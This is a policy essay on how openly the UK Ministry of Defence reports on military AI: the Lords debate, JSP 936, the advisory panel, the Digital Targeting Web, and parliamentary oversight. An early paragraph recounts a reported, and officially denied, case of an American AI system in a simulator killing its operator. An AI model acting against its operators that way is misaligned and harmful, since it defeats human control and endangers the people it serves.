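Some peers doubted that more scrutiny would help. Erroll wanted scrutiny, but warned that Parliament was "no good at scrutinising at high speed" and could slow the forces down. His objection would be serious if members had to approve each system before use, but the Committee had not asked for that, and publishing minutes and yearly figures would not delay anyone.

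Stevens worried about the effect on officials. He thought peacetime caution was already holding back trials, and wanted Parliament to give those who run budgets considerable latitude, without "post-hoc 'Gotcha' censure". People who expect public criticism for a failed experiment may well run fewer. Hamilton, who was just as keen on military AI, saw a case for openness about failures. During the inquiry, newspapers had reported that an American AI system went wrong in a simulator and killed its operator. The Committee asked the United States about it and was told it had never happened. Hamilton didn't know whether to believe this, but regretted the lack of openness, because airlines share information about accidents, which makes flying safer.

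Lord Lisvane gave the government "two cheers". He welcomed its promises on human control and its review of the panel. He said, however, that ministers had accepted the recommendation on accountability but "seemingly make no effort to show how accountability would be achieved". The Hansard record supports his criticism. Minto told the House that openness to challenge, including from Parliament, was important, but did not name a mechanism for accountability.

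Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the Committee, was harsher and called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". He had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date, and complained that the government "totally ignored this request". This was a little unfair, since the Committee did not ask for such a mechanism in any of the 36 conclusions and recommendations that the government had to answer. But Mitchell also asked Minto directly to suggest a structure for keeping the subject under review, and Minto did not offer one in his closing speech.

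## What has come out since 2024, and what it shows

Labour came to power in a general election three months after the Lords debated the government's reply. The Ministry has since published Part 1 of JSP 936, a report by the senior officials who oversee AI ethics, and a good deal about the Digital Targeting Web. This material is relevant to three questions on which the Ministry and its critics still disagree: whether the Ministry can describe its systems and safeguards without helping an enemy, whether outside advisers can replace public scrutiny, and whether sharing information privately gives Parliament real oversight.

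### Rules and safeguards

The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 Part 1 (2024) turns the five ethical principles into detailed instructions for staff, and its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes how they are being carried out. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits an annual statement on how the organisation follows the rules, with auditable evidence. Staff manage most risks at the lowest appropriate level, but novel, contentious or higher-risk uses of AI may need approval from very senior officials or ministers.

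This information would be almost useless to an enemy. In its 2022 policy, the Ministry promised to publish this information about safeguards, and it has kept that part of its promise.

The officers' report does not show whether the safeguards work. It does not name any targeting system, test result or approval, and it presents most findings without identifying the organisations they concern. For example, over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but a reader can't tell whether the Army was one of them. Their absence would matter far more there than at the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The Ministry also concluded that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but did not publish the statements behind that judgement.

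In the report, the Ministry of Defence called its use of responsible AI practices "formative" and described a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge in all the statements. It admitted that it had not finished turning policy into guidance for particular uses. In the summary, it promises to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text doesn't list them.

The senior officers could not have told readers much about a particular weapon in any case, because they do not test or certify systems. The teams that build and run the systems have that evidence. The Ministry could settle whether publication is safe by publishing a page on one targeting tool already in use, covering what it does, where a person decides, who approved it and when it last passed a review. If officials thought a line on that page was dangerous, they could be asked to name the harm, as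 the defence exemption in the Freedom of Information Act already requires.

### The Digital Targeting Web

The Ministry has come closest to such a page with the Digital Targeting Web, which it announced in May 2025. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs members of both Houses, describes it as a series of connected systems that will support decisions by human operators. The Army's Project Asgard, which helps soldiers find and attack distant targets, contributes to the web. The government committed to delivering a first version in 2026 and the wider web in 2027.

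The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, which tells companies which problems the forces need to solve. It warns that classification limits the detail. The Ministry released it on 20 March 2026 and planned a new version every quarter.

In one of the book's scenarios, surveillance aircraft and other sensors collect large amounts of data, which AI searches for potential threats. Machine learning then ranks the targets by risk and mission aims, and commanders receive recommendations in real time. Human operators validate the results and check that they comply with the rules of engagement. Meanwhile, the AI redirects drones to keep watch.

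The table sorts the public information on the programme by kind. Most of it comes from the Challenge Book.

| Kind of information | What the public can read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The aim of faster targeting, with imagined missions from the Arctic to the Levant | Little of importance |
| Human role | People validate the software's recommendations | Which steps can run without a person, and who sets the limits |
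| Safeguards | Permanent audit trails, explanations of outputs and automatic checks on updates, as things the Ministry wants | Whether any of these work yet, and whether the programme has passed a legal review |
| Test results | The forces tried out a first version in Norway (Janes) and an Asgard prototype in Estonia (POST) | How often the software was wrong |
| Technical detail | General principles, such as modular design | The architecture and technical standards |

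The Ministry also told companies that its data sits in separate systems that do not share it well, that units in the field have little computing power and that satellite coverage in the far north is poor. An enemy would probably learn more from those admissions than from a statement of who approves a strike. The Ministry accepted the risk because it needed suppliers to understand the problem.

The Ministry also disclosed the purpose of software it bought for the Army. In July 2025, it published a tender notice for AI to support the "Decide" part of finding and attacking targets, and 26 companies later won contracts, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. So far, the Ministry has been most open about what its military AI is for when it wanted companies to build it.

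#### "Human by exception"

The Challenge Book is less clear about the role of people. It says that "Humans need to remain in the loop", but the same sentence continues with "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that the machine takes the decisions and people help, though the scenario beside it suggests that the Ministry meant the opposite.

Slides from the same month made the question more pressing. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, quoted "automation by default, human by exception" as one of the strategic principles in a presentation that the Ministry's targeting team had prepared for an industry day. On 13 November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on what appear to be the same slides, released under the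 Freedom of Information Act, but gave the wording as "autonomous by default, human by exception".

The two versions could mean quite different things. Automation may be just software that converts files and forwards images, whereas an autonomous system makes choices. Neither version specifies which steps would involve a person only in exceptional cases.

In a hypothetical case from POST, a radar detects a suspected enemy tank, and a commander learns that a drone is near enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. POST does not say who then gives the order to fire. If the principle in the slides covers only detection and matching, a person still gives the order, and the slides are consistent with the Challenge Book. If it also covers the order, a person would step in only to stop an attack, which is hard to reconcile with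 keeping humans in the loop.

Tollast and colleagues describe a possible version of the targeting web in which a drone checks a target that a satellite has found and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit, with nobody involved between detection and strike. Even that would not necessarily breach the 2022 policy, because limits set in advance can count as context-appropriate human involvement.

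The slides therefore don't prove that the Ministry has broken its policy. They do support Drone Wars UK's complaint that the standard is "vague to the point of meaninglessness", since a system that needs approval for every strike and one that needs none could both meet it. That slightly overstates the problem, because the policy also requires named people to answer for the outcome and to have clear means of control.

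The vagueness may reflect uncertainty as well as secrecy. Tollast and colleagues found that practitioners often lacked a shared understanding of how their jobs would change, and that the structure of the work was still unclear. The Ministry can't publish a division of labour it hasn't settled, but it could say that it is still unsettled.

#### Speed and safeguards

Another principle in the slides was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues thought this misunderstood what safeguards are for, because legal reviews and technical checks add steps and so cannot speed up targeting.

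This is a little hard on the Ministry, because software can make a safeguard faster. It could, for example, compare a target with a list of protected sites in one second, when an officer used to need ten minutes. But the principle requires that safeguards not slow things down, and some of them have to. A lawyer may need time to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Several practitioners told the researchers that they doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards when Britain's enemies did not feel bound by them. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales supported the research, so the criticism does not come from opponents of military technology, though RUSI says it kept its independence.

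After the Army awarded the contracts, Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, objected more broadly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will inevitably kill more civilians, according to Computer Weekly. Tollast and colleagues were more cautious, noting that there is little detailed public data on whether forces that use such systems carry out all the critical checks. They pointed out that a force could test this by comparing its strike records with what actually happened, provided it was willing to discuss mistakes in public.

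#### What the release says about secrecy

The Ministry had prepared the slides for companies, and RUSI had quoted from them, before the Bureau's story appeared. Their release under the Act suggests that officials saw no harm in disclosing them, or thought the public interest outweighed any harm. No security objection stopped the public from learning something important about the intended human role. But the public had to wait for outsiders to find it, even though the Ministry had promised to be "as transparent as possible" on that subject. Any damage the phrase caused was embarrassment, which the defence exemption does not cover.

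This tells us much less about test results, which could show an enemy where to hide. RUSI quoted a goal from the slides as "XX targets in XX time", which suggests a compromise. The Ministry could publish what it measures and withhold the numbers, at least until they are out of date.

Some technical detail might also be safe to share. In November 2026, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* recommended that the Ministry publish the programme's reference architecture and standards so that the forces and industry could build compatible systems. The recommendation was meant to improve procurement, not accountability, but a diagram showing how the parts connect and where a person must approve the next step would do much to explain what "human by exception" means.

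### Advisers in place of the public

In 2024 the government declined to consult the public, citing its Ethics Advisory Panel among other reasons. A good argument for relying on the panel is that advisers with the right clearance can examine error rates and operating limits that no ministry would publish, and can spend longer on them than most members of Parliament.

However, the panel has met infrequently. It had met six times by September 2023 and ten times by October 2025, or about once every six months between those dates. The minutes the Ministry released in spring 2024 let outsiders see some of its work, but those of the first three meetings were by then nearly two years old or older.

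The Committee had also asked for an annual transparency report. The nearest equivalent is the officers' report of October 2025, which the Ministry of Defence called part of its "transparency commitment". In the report's one paragraph on the panel, the Ministry said that members had reviewed draft policy, proposed good practice from elsewhere and examined real cases, but it did not name the cases, quote any advice or say what had changed as a result. The Ministry did not commit to another edition, although the officers' annual statements would supply the material for one.

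According to a report in November 2026, the panel had not met since December 2025. If so, it could not have discussed the March slides, the Challenge Book or the August agreement to train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data at a meeting. Members may have commented in writing, but the Ministry decides how the panel works, and members can't challenge anything if the Ministry doesn't consult them. RUSI's researchers have no formal role, yet they published a specific criticism of the slides within five months.

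The Ministry also gets outside advice from sources other than the panel. Most of the Ministry's organisations told it that they had sought external challenge while developing AI, and an expert group from industry and universities has shared lessons with the senior officers. Some of these people know the technology far better than any House of Lords committee. But companies that hope to sell to the Ministry may be less suited to telling it to stop. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) lists reliance on private contractors among the causes for concern about human control, along with secrecy and weak safeguards.

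The number of meetings will not show whether advisers are an adequate substitute. The Ministry could publish each set of minutes within a few months, with its reply to each piece of advice. One documented case of a project changing course after the panel objected would be better evidence than anything published about the panel so far.

### What Parliament receives

In 2024 the government promised to share sensitive information with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms", which it did not name. Several ministers have since been responsible for that promise. In the summer of 2026 alone, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary in a few months, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). A new minister can take over a written procedure for briefing a committee more easily than a predecessor's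 good intentions.

Labour has not obviously changed the policy. The officers' report, published fifteen months after the election, refers readers to the Conservative government's reply to the Lords for more on AI's benefits, risks and harms. In October 2026 a Foreign Office minister, Uma Kumaran, said that the UK promotes the "safe, legal and ethical" use of military AI, and listed work with the United Nations and NATO (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). She did not mention disclosure at home, but the question was about international cooperation.

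Members have learned some facts about the Digital Targeting Web by asking. In January 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told one member about a new office to coordinate the programme, according to Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026). In February he said that the forces would receive the first elements that year and that the web was not a traditional procurement programme, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year* (2026). These answers help members follow the timetable, but they do not help them judge how well the software works.

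The kind of procurement Pollard described also makes scrutiny harder. Parliament can examine an aircraft when the Ministry orders it and again when it enters service, but the Digital Targeting Web will keep changing, so there may never be a finished system to inspect. An earlier RUSI commentary, *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, criticised a "dearth of outcome metrics". Without stated outcomes, even a well-briefed committee would struggle to tell whether the programme was succeeding.

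The House of Commons has also reported on AI in defence, in *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, and the government has replied. The Ministry of Defence cites the reply for its account of training. Training matters to oversight because many of the Ministry's organisations lack qualified staff, but expertise inside the Ministry does not give Parliament information about what a targeting system does.

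Parliament's own experts at POST published a clear and useful briefing in May 2026, with the Ministry's help, but its examples are hypothetical and it gives no error rates. It also says the UK has a policy of "meaningful human control". The Ministry's own standard is context-appropriate human involvement, which Tollast and colleagues describe as the British way of implementing meaningful control. A member who knew only the briefing's phrase might well expect a person to approve every strike.

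Private access could add most here. Tollast and colleagues expect that in a large war, with hundreds of strikes a day, ministers would no longer be closely involved in individual operations. Junior and mid-level commanders would take most of the decisions, and ministers would have to set more precise limits beforehand. In British practice, a targeting directive defines the permitted targets and who may take which decisions, while the rules of engagement set out when forces may use their weapons. Separate lists restrict or forbid attacks on particular sites.

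Publishing those documents in full would help an enemy. But if people control the web mainly through limits set in advance, a committee that has never seen any of those limits can't really judge whether the control is adequate. Members would also need the trial results, because a limit such as "tanks only" does little good if the software often mistakes tractors for tanks.

Private briefings before a system enters use would at least let members raise their doubts while the forces could still act on them. The alternative is to wait for something to go wrong. A Ministry official told the RUSI researchers that the damage from a strike now appears on social media at once, "leading to demands of accountability from ministers".

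Some such briefings may have taken place since 2024 without outsiders knowing. The Ministry could clear this up with little effort. When an MP asked about its contacts with industry, Pollard listed the events since July 2025, including open forums at an arms fair and a workshop led by RUSI (Parallel Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2025). A similar list for select committees could give the date and broad subject of each private briefing, whether members saw test results and operating limits, and how many of their requests the Ministry refused.
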